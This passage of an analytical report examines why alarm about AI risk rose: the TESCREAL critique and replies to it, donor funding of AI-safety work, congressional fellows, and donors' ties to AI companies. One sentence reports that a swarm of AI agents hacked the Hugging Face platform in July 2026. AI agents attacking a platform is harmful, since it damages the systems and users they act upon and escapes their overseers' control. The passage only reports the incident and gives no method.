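Torres's own history went in the opposite order, with fear of the technology coming before any wish for a posthuman paradise. Kurzweil had written, optimistically, that a planet like ours has a "better than even chance of making it through" its century of computational growth. Torres was "mortified", and thought that perhaps nobody should develop such technologies at all. Torres told Sirius much the same story in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, adding that the second paper Torres ever published was a critique of transhumanism. Torres became a transhumanist only later, after deciding that nothing could stop the technology. One person's history doesn't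 refute a theory, but this case matters more because Torres is the theory's co-author.

The account has also changed since 2023. Jacobin (2025) presents a version in which many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, which Torres describes as a preference for human extinction. This version brings doomers and accelerationists even closer together, since Torres thinks biological people have little place in either side's ideal future. It also makes ordinary people's fear of AI harder to explain with the TESCREAL bundle, because people who tell a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity are presumably not worried about which kind of digital beings will replace them.

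### What the tech leaders say they believe

Torres quotes Elon Musk the most. In 2022 Musk shared a paper by Bostrom with the line "Likely the most important paper ever written", and he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". His company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI. But Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, so his 2022 remarks are poor evidence of what first alarmed him. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a better candidate for the source of his alarm, and Globaia lists both Musk and Thiel among those it influenced. Much of the book argues that a superintelligence would be hard to control, and a reader can accept that without sharing transhumanist goals such as living forever.

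Sam Altman's statements are mostly hopeful. He has said we will have "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out". He has questioned longtermism's "branding", though he also said "galaxies are indeed at risk". He joined the waiting list of Nectome, a company that preserves brains for possible uploading later, and put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on extending human life.

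In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated before saying yes, then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies and minds. Jaan Tallinn says he became alarmed about AI in 2009, when he came across Yudkowsky's essays.

Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but this is weak evidence that he saw himself as one. Critics had coined the word as a criticism only a few months earlier, so he was probably teasing them.

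Torres is right that these men expect technology to transform the human condition and that several of them want to live to see it. But only some of them have been frightened of AI. Musk and Tallinn clearly have, and Altman has sounded frightened at times. Andreessen isn't frightened, though he believes in the transformation as much as anyone on the list.

### The eugenics claim

According to DAIR, the paper's thesis is that much of the motivation for AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. California forcibly sterilised people on this basis from 1909 to 1979. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave that began in the 1990s, when genetic technology made it seem possible to improve people within one generation and by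 personal choice. They count transhumanism as part of this wave.

Some of the links are well documented. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. His essay on the idea came out two years before he took office, although Globaia states at one point that he developed it while president. Members of the Extropians' list discussed race and intelligence in 1996, and some worried that the press would call them neo-eugenicists. Bostrom, then 23, wrote to the list that year that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur.

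Torres found that email and publicised it in early 2023, and Bostrom apologised. Torres says Bostrom regretted the slur but never withdrew the claim. That is a little harsh, because Bostrom's statement repudiated the whole email. But on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, he said only that the question was outside his expertise and that he would leave it to others. Many readers found that answer evasive, and they had some reason to.

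Torres also quotes a passage on "dysgenic" pressures from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places, and that over a long time humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". The quotation is accurate, and it is fair to ask why he listed this alongside nuclear war. Bostrom did list it as a danger, as Torres says, but he then more or less dismissed it, saying that measured IQ had been rising for a century and that natural evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the question moot.

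The best evidence of the preoccupation with IQ comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*. She reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring its contacts that deducted points for an IQ below 120 and gave low scores to people working on poverty or climate change and high scores to those working on AI. The system was a trial and Cremer is the only witness to it, but its design suggests that the preoccupation was real and unhealthy.

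The inference from these facts to a common ancestry is weaker. It is strongest for transhumanism and the three movements closest to it, but even there a historian would want to know whether More and Morrow took more than a word from Huxley. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as a second root alongside eugenics.

The TESCREAL genealogy is wrong about effective altruism. *Against TESCREALISM*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, replies that the movement goes back to MacAskill and Ord and did not come out of eugenics. Torres's essay suggests that effective altruism can be seen as what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. But Ord and MacAskill started their giving pledge in Oxford to help the global poor, in the same year that Yudkowsky started LessWrong. Globaia's own summary of the paper says that effective altruism began with poverty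 and turned to the far future later. The rationalists influenced that turn, but they did not found the movement.

The eugenics history has one plausible connection to fear of AI. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity, which people have more or less of, will find it easy to imagine a machine with much more of it. Gebru and Torres trace the obsession with IQ to the first eugenicists, and contributors to the 2007 book on AGI knew that "general intelligence" was a touchy subject because of the controversy over race and IQ. Still, a person can reject IQ tests altogether and worry about a system that is better than people at writing code, planning and persuasion. The eugenics material is mostly evidence about the character of the early transhumanists, and it adds very little to an explanation of why anyone else came to fear AI.

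### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Torres's essay defines "TESCREAList" in two ways. Near the beginning, the term means someone who endorses "most or all" of the ideologies in the bundle. Later, it means anyone "linked to more than one" of them. These definitions cover very different groups of people, which causes problems when one applies them to actual cases.

Yudkowsky passes both tests. He was an Extropian, and he founded both rationalism and an institute named after the Singularity. The term TESCREAL fits him, but it doesn't fit everyone in the debate as well.

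Goertzel easily meets the looser test through his transhumanism, Extropianism and cosmism. He fits the "most or all" test less well, since he isn't known as a rationalist, an effective altruist or a longtermist. He is also not a doomer. In 2010 he wrote a well-known essay explaining why he disagreed with the Singularity Institute's "scary idea", and he still criticizes the AI-risk movement.

MacAskill passes the looser test because he is a founder of effective altruism and a leading longtermist. But longtermism came out of effective altruism, so these two links are almost one link counted twice. Torres also calls him an advocate of transhumanism, which would link him to three of the seven ideologies.

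Andreessen is the hardest case. Globaia names the main figures in each of the seven ideologies, and he isn't among them. He counts as "linked to" the bundle because his writing shares some of its themes, such as augmented intelligence and interstellar flight, and because the paper treats accelerationism as a variant of it. The phrase is so loose that it covers both a man who founded a movement and Andreessen, who attacks two of the seven ideologies and sounds like some of the others.

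An effective altruist might have no interest in transhumanism, doubt longtermism, and think there is a fair chance that AI will kill her and her children by 2050. She is linked to only one of the ideologies, so she is not a TESCREAList by either definition, yet she is afraid of AI and may well work on it full time. If she came to find longtermism persuasive, she would become a TESCREAList under the looser definition, even if her fear and her reasons for it had not changed. That definition sorts people by their associations, which does not explain what they expect AI to do.

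Torres has since answered part of this in a list of replies to common questions, denying ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym belongs to the movement. Torres excludes effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare. The correction is sensible, but it doesn't address the woman in the example, who cares about AI and not about the stars.

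Torres hasn't always kept to it, either. In November 2026 Torres wrote that effective altruism "in the context of Silicon Valley" means longtermism, and that longtermism is just libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, on utilitarian foundations. That would make effective altruism in Silicon Valley the same movement as longtermism, although the acronym lists them separately. And many longtermists are neither libertarians nor strict utilitarians.

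### Brennan's objections, and the charge of conspiracy thinking

Ozy Brennan, who writes the blog Thing of Things and belongs to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, replied to Torres in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in the same circles. Despite these ties, Brennan thinks "TESCREAL" can be useful for showing confused outsiders the premises that Silicon Valley's arguments rest on and that its residents hardly notice. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free speech and equality before the law. One would need the term "liberal democracy" to name what they share.

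The main complaint is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Brennan also disputes how dangerous the beliefs are. Torres emphasises thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an unimaginably large number of people feel a speck in the eye. Brennan answers that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that nobody has been in a position to act on this one. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, advises people not to take harmful jobs. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy spend on people alive today as well as on the far future. In Brennan's view, Torres shows the movement only raising money, talking to governments and coaching people for interviews, as every other movement does.

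Brennan acknowledges a weak point in this defence. Unlike most philosophers, rationalists and effective altruists sometimes act on their conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". They talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that one should stop following an argument before it leads to something monstrous, but nobody has a principled rule for when to stop. Sam Bankman-Fried is the obvious reason to worry about that, yet Brennan mentions him only briefly, pointing out that the community condemned the fraud.

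Brennan also overreaches in one place, by reducing the dispute to one about facts and saying that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That is right for somebody who expects extinction within thirty years, but somebody who puts the chance at one in ten thousand may decide whether to spend a career on the risk based on how much they value future generations. Brennan does not answer the eugenics claim.

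In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attack the TESCREAL account from the left. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025) introduces Hughes as executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. Hughes has a stake in the dispute because he founded the institute with Bostrom in 2004. He and Sennesh accuse the critics of imagining a toxic creed promoted by a network of elites, companies and universities. They argue that a proper history would find a progressive wing in each of the seven philosophies, and that condemning them wholesale has discouraged thinking about humanity's future just when emerging technologies call for it. They share some of the critics' dislike of the billionaires. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* makes a similar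 but nonpolitical complaint that the label reduces a varied set of ideas to the worst things any of their adherents have said.

Nearly all of Gebru and Torres's evidence comes from books, public posts and press reports, so "conspiracy", which implies secrecy, is the wrong word for what they describe. Some effective altruists rejected the word too when the article appeared. They thought that the overlaps were obvious, that nearly every label in the acronym fits both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that lumping people together in an unflattering way doesn't make someone a conspiracy theorist. They also pointed out that support for choosing the genes of one's children is common in these circles. *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence.

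A better objection, close to the one Hughes and Sennesh made, is that if the test for membership is a link to more than one of seven movements, a researcher who looks for links will find them. One could pick seven other things that were popular around San Francisco in the same years, such as Burning Man, psychedelics, meditation retreats, open-source software, cryptocurrency, paleo diets and libertarianism. Many of the same founders would have ties to several of them, and to each other through them, but no one would conclude that this bundle had caused the race to AGI. Gebru and Torres have a better case because their seven movements include beliefs about intelligent machines, so their argument has to rest on the content of those beliefs rather than on the network of ties.

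*Against TESCREALISM* says that its author doesn't know what about half of the seven ideologies are, and that most effective altruists the author knows don't either. Torres could reply with Brennan's example of the peasant, since people can hold a worldview without having a name for it. That may be so, but then someone has to find out what they believe by asking a decent number of them, and the TESCREAL paper didn't do that.

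### The account in 2026

The word has stayed in use since the Twitter quarrel. Maréchal explains the industry's "cult" to policymakers along these lines, and Globaia has turned the paper into a timeline with clickable names. In November 2026 Torres reported that home-made magazines about the TESCREAL worldview were circulating in Seattle. Torres was also founding an institute, not yet named, to oppose that worldview, and was seeking funders and hoping to reach the young progressives who had just won seats in Congress.

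The same newsletter discusses a New York Times profile of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under Torres's own heading, "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList". The profile's reporting is some of the best evidence for the TESCREAL account. At Princeton in 2007, Amodei talked to a visiting friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, which he had just read, and said that the Singularity could come within their lifetimes. According to Torres's summary, Yudkowsky's work also shaped Amodei's outlook, and Amodei has long worried that the Singularity could go badly. His hope and fear seem to have developed together, years before he had an AI company to promote or anything else to gain from either, much as Gebru and Torres would predict.

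### A shared worldview and an unshared fear

Amodei, Yudkowsky and Andreessen all think that AI could transform the human condition, but Amodei builds it while warning about it, Yudkowsky wants to stop it, and Andreessen wants it sooner. Their shared belief can't explain why they differ. The obvious explanation is that they disagree about how hard it would be to keep control of a machine cleverer than its makers. Yudkowsky's change of mind about the Singularity supports this, because he kept his hopes for humanity's future in space.

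The worldview does explain why these people were thinking about AGI in 2000 or 2007, when most computer scientists found the subject embarrassing. Transhumanists took the possibility of AGI seriously very early, which they had to do before they could fear it. The worldview may be most of the reason the first few hundred believers came to worry about AI.

The TESCREAL bundle explains much less about why people who came later worry about AI. Torres, its best-known opponent, has given up transhumanism and regards longtermism as dangerous, yet has written that if technology keeps developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Such alarm therefore doesn't depend on accepting the bundle's ideas. Most of the Americans who told Politico's pollsters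 that they saw a risk to humanity must have come to that view without ever sharing the bundle's hopes, since few of them can have heard of Extropianism.

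## How much of the rise can donors' money explain?

According to the patronage explanation, a few hundred people with an unusual worry, who would not normally end up advising senators, did so because rich donors paid for it. Donors pay people to study AI risk who would otherwise have taken other jobs, fund institutes where they can work, and then pay for some of them to spend a year in a government office. None of this requires donors to bribe anyone or change anyone's mind. When a reporter or legislator wants an expert on AI, many of the experts available owe their salaries to the same few fortunes. Other worries, perhaps just as sensible, had no billionaire funding them and never got that far.

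Most of the gifts are on public record, so this explanation is easier to test than theories about engineers' private hopes. If it is right, recognition of AI risk should have risen after the money arrived, and the biggest changes should have followed the biggest gifts.

### The sums

| Period | Largest gifts | Standing of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2013 | Thiel, about $1.6 million in all to Yudkowsky's institute; Tallinn, about the same, some of it later | A small community forms online |
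| 2014–2016 | Musk, $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | Some scientists and reporters take notice |
| 2017–2021 | Open Philanthropy, $30 million to OpenAI and $101.9 million to a Georgetown think tank; Buterin, about $665 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute | Little change outside the industry |
| 2022–2023 | FTX Future Fund, about $160 million committed before it collapsed | Public alarm in 2023 |
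| 2024–2026 | Coefficient Giving, nearly $490 million in 2025 for long-term and existential risk | A lull, then more alarm in September 2026 |

The early gifts were small. *Top Contributors*, a list kept by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn, whose figure includes any matching gifts his money drew in. Thiel's first gifts were $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and half of a $400,000 match in May 2007, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a site for longevity enthusiasts and a weak source.

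According to press reports at the time, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015. The institute's *Finances* lists him as the source of seed money for the first academic grant programme in AI safety, but does not give the amount.

Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so they are easy to check. It gave OpenAI $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In January 2019, its $55 million grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). It gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing the three grants to $101.9 million. The often-quoted figure of $42 million for CSET in 2021, which appears in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, is slightly too high for the August grant.

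Vitalik Buterin's gift needs the biggest correction. In 2021 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins that InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, values at $665.8 million. That is more than the institute's entire revenue for the year, which was $549.5 million in the tax filing reproduced by Intellispect. The institute didn't spend most of the gift on its own work. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it passed $372.7 million to other charitable organisations in 2022 and finished 2023 with less than $2 million in assets. It now funds itself from an endowment, which must therefore be held elsewhere. In 2024, according to an earlier edition of its *Finances*, it spent $17 million and received $85,000 from new donors. Its spending reached $46.2 million in 2025.

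Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022, according to reporters who covered FTX's collapse. That total covered work on pandemics and many other causes as well as AI, and some grantees never received their money.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts about $840 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, of which nearly $490 million (58%) was for "long-term and existential risk", mostly AI safety. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says that Coefficient directed over $1 billion that year. Jacobin used an outside database of grants, so the missing $160 million or more may be grants that Coefficient didn't publish. Long-term risk's share of the larger total would be about 49% if none of the missing money went to it and about 65% if all of it did. Either way, Jacobin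 is right that this is now a very large part of what Coefficient does.

### Did attention follow the money?

Public attention to AI risk didn't follow donors' money at all closely. Between 2017 and 2021 the sums grew from millions to hundreds of millions, but AI risk stayed a specialist subject. Public alarm arrived in the spring of 2023, a few months after one of the field's largest donors had gone bankrupt. Coefficient raised its total giving by more than half in 2025, but by March 2026 commentators were asking why people had stopped talking about the apocalypse.

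A defender of the patronage explanation can answer that donations take time to have an effect. An institute founded in 2019 needs a few years to hire people, publish and get to know congressional staff, so grants from 2017 to 2021 might well produce results in 2023. The two documents that made the news that spring support this. The Future of Life Institute, which Buterin had funded, published the letter calling for a pause. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy had given the center $5.2 million a few months earlier, according to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Without donors, the letter and the statement might never have appeared, or might have come later and from somebody else.

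Almost any theory of this kind can be made to fit the evidence if it allows a delay of unknown length. The Future of Life Institute had already published an open letter on AI in January 2015, with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signatories, and no government acted on it. The comparison with 2023 is imperfect because the institute had much less money in 2015, but an open letter costs very little. The biggest change by 2023 was that the people reading the letter had used ChatGPT. The money helps to explain why organisations had a letter ready, but it doesn't explain well why anyone outside the field read it.

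The donors' money is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, which is about 800 times Coefficient's $490 million. Jacobin cites Anthropic's stock market listing at around $1.5 trillion to argue that few problems in history have been less neglected. But that figure is what investors will pay for a company that sells AI, not what anyone is spending to make AI safe.

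The ratio of 800 to one is not a good reason to dismiss the donors, though, because spending like Amazon's on data centres isn't meant to change people's minds about extinction. For most of this period, hardly anyone except the donors would pay a researcher to think about the subject full time, so even a few salaries made a big difference to the field.

A fairer comparison is with money spent on the opposite message. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to oppose AI regulation and counter the warnings of prominent researchers, started with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Fortune, 2025). Alarm was back in the headlines about a year later. One case proves little, but this one suggests that money alone doesn't determine the public mood.

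### Who persuaded whom?

The original arguments cost almost nothing. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places "Creating Friendly AI" and Yudkowsky's other early texts before Thiel became a donor, sometime between 2004 and 2009. Thiel's money mattered later, because it helped support the institute while Yudkowsky was writing the essays that built LessWrong. But Thiel is unlikely to have been paying to spread fear of AI. Live Forever Club describes him as a believer in the singularity who thinks it desirable, and his 2006 gift went to a fundraising drive called the Singularity Challenge.

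The later donors were worried before they gave. Tallinn dates his alarm to reading Yudkowsky in 2009. Fortune (2020) traces it to his investment in DeepMind. If Tallinn's date is right, the investment came later, because DeepMind was founded in 2010. In either account, he was alarmed before he helped to start the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Musk also gave public warnings in 2014, before he made his gift.

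Open Philanthropy is the most instructive case because its people started out unconvinced. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran it, posted a long critique on LessWrong explaining why he wouldn't recommend giving money to Yudkowsky's institute. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the current chief executive, was also a bit sceptical of the AI work when he joined to research global health. Berger told Smith that the organisation came round because it judged that the danger was unlikely but would matter so much that it deserved attention. In 2017 Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to work on safety.

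Even after Karnofsky changed his mind, the people who had first made the argument were not the main recipients of the money. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI got that year. By April 2026, MIRI had received $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, less than a sixth of CSET's total.

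So donors didn't invent AI risk, and the critics who imply that they did have the order wrong. But patronage still explains a good deal of its rise. Many people have written persuasive essays about neglected dangers. The essays on AI risk persuaded men who had made fortunes in software, and who perhaps found it easier than most to believe that software could change everything. If the same essays had instead persuaded a few hundred people of ordinary means, the arguments would be no better or worse, but the think tank at Georgetown would not exist.

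### What the grants bought

Parts of Open Philanthropy's own explanation of its OpenAI grant resemble the patronage explanation. It expected that working closely with a leading AI company would help with "raising the general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk and improve the careers of researchers who wanted to do such work. It also hoped to be in a better position to promote its own ideas within AI. In a sense, the $30 million bought access to OpenAI, since the case for the grant rested more on the partnership and the board seat than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

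Money can buy legitimacy and careers, and both followed the donations, but control was harder to get. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Its directors included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then helped to found CSET. Altman was back within a week, and Toner lost her seat.

CSET gave donors a route to policymakers. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents, and it wanted them to have better advice. It also worried, though critics seldom mention this, that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. A donor trying to frighten Congress would be unlikely to have that concern. CSET's first 120 or so reports covered subjects such as military AI, robotics patents and "small data", according to The Hoya, so a large part of the $101.9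 million paid for fairly ordinary security research. The total value of grants labelled "AI risk" therefore overstates how much donors spent on spreading fear.

The funder and its critics agree that its grants affected policy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Open Philanthropy spent more than $580 million on building a field of researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI. It quotes Berger as saying that without the grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" after ChatGPT. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate the effect, because a foundation wants to show that its grants achieved something and its critics want it to look powerful.

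Berger's claim about institutions is safer. He told Smith that organisations like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. It was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Universities and companies might eventually have produced something similar, but there was nobody else to fund Redwood when it was getting started.

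### The fellows in the Senate

In 2023 Politico investigated the most direct case of donors' money reaching lawmakers. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees that deal with technology, and at CSET and the RAND Corporation.

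Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for people to work in government.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest, with the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

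Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Both men pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional technology fellows.

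Some of this is hard to reconcile with a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, the organisation invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it added that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot also didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Skaggs has the stronger argument, because disclosure would have done Horizon very little harm.

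Stretton's rule about funders is reasonable, but his description of the fellows is not quite right. A foundation whose main donor owned shares in an AI company paid their salaries, which is different from the AI industry sending its own staff. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's story for Fortune, exaggerated it by writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The arrangement wasn't secret, though most people in Washington probably didn't know who was paying. Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, and Open Philanthropy stated on a web page that fellows would be involved in drafting legislation.

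Politico's reporting gives much stronger evidence that the fellows had access than that they changed policy. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mainly on a law about computer chips and science funding, and then got a permanent job with the committee. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. None of this shows that a senator changed position because of a fellow, though any reporter would struggle to detect a junior aide's influence on a draft.

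The better evidence of influence involves RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an effective altruist and researcher there, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. That same month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave $10 million for biosecurity. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations and that the proposal wasn't a RAND report. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel. Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already frightened.

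Supporters and critics of the network agreed that Congress was short of people who understood the technology, which is why a few fellows could matter so much. The computer scientist Deborah Raji complained to Politico that civil rights groups were trying to build a rival network but were badly outmatched. Weeks later ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Money had given the AI risk network a head start of several years in Washington, but other donors could buy access too.

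### Donors with stakes in the companies

The people giving the money were close to the people building AI. When Open Philanthropy made its OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A year earlier Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. In 2023 Asana and OpenAI still shared a director, Adam D'Angelo.

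The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in the 2021 funding round that Tallinn led, and Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million in 2022. By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who had handled the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and by then the head of RAND, was one of five members of the trust Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was married to Karnofsky.

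Levine told Politico that the OpenAI grant had bought no shares and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said that his investment, like his charitable giving, was meant to make AI safer, and promised to put any returns back into his philanthropic work.

It is hard to see these holdings as a motive for spreading fear. Moskovitz was already worth billions from Facebook, and his foundation was paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed. A shareholder in an AI company could lose a lot if governments take the warnings seriously and stop the company's work. He gains only if the rules hurt his company's rivals more, as critics say licensing would. The more believable danger is that the ties affect what grantees feel able to say. A researcher may hesitate to write that Anthropic should shut down when their funder owns part of the company and the funder's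 former chief is married to the company's president.

Critics in 2026 expect this problem to get much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI employees are about to become very rich from their companies' stock market listings, and many at Anthropic have close ties to effective altruism. Semafor (2026), in *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects the movement to receive tens of billions of dollars. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, cited by Smith, estimates that the two listings will create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes, though AI safety's share is unknown. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example is Redwood, which investigated a failure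 at OpenAI and depends on grants from a foundation that expects its next wave of donors to come from AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants people outside the movement to take the lead instead.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". So far, the figures support this. Donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's money, supplied just over $200 million of the $1 billion or more that Coefficient directed in 2025. Most of the rest came from a fortune made at Facebook. Stan is describing an influx of money that has only begun, so it can't explain why people became alarmed in 2023.

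Donors' money could well affect which kind of alarm about AI gains the most support from now on. A donor with Anthropic shares can readily fund research on making models safer, which Anthropic also wants, but will be less inclined to fund a campaign to stop Anthropic from building them. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause, takes no money from AI companies and can afford this because of a gift of cryptocurrency. If the critics are right, groups that want to halt AI development will increasingly need gifts like that one, while groups that want to help the companies develop AI carefully will have more money than they can easily spend.

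## How did an organised movement spread the concern?

The movement explanation describes where the people who wanted donor-funded fellowships came from and how they came to agree with one another. Its most careful version is the 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Ahmed presented it as work in progress at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, before First Monday published it alongside Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL paper.

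The paper borrows two terms from the study of science. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) quotes the standard definition, in which an epistemic community is a network of professionals with "recognised expertise" in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Ahmed and colleagues define it more loosely, as a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Their definition doesn't require outsiders to recognise the members as experts, which is sensible here because critics dispute whether they deserve that recognition.

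An epistemic culture is the set of habits and arrangements by which such a group decides what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who popularised the term, found that particle physicists and molecular biologists do this very differently. So a field can have an unusual epistemic culture and still do good science.

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed explained that the team began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund and asked who was doing AI safety work. It then studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A search that starts from a funder's grants will mostly find people the funder reached and miss anyone who became worried without the money. It will also include some people with very weak ties, such as the computer science professors Ahmed described to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*,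 who had used the fund's money to get out of a semester's teaching and never asked what the donor believed. The paper can therefore show how the community works, but not how much of the world's concern about AI came from it.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Ahmed says recruits come mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They start with the blogs, then read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Career advisers then point them towards jobs.

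The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, shows how a reader becomes a member. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a job in alignment isn't enough to get in, and newcomers have to win "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Posts get fast, detailed comments, and other members build on them within days or weeks. These commenters will catch mathematical mistakes but are less likely to question an assumption that drew them all to the forum.

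Forecasting gives the movement's members a shared way to express how worried they are. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes forecasters as a community with its own norms, such as stating beliefs as probabilities and revising them in light of new data. Members of AI safety reading groups do this with "P(doom)", their estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends badly, and a student who has to give an estimate joins the discussion even if the estimate is low.

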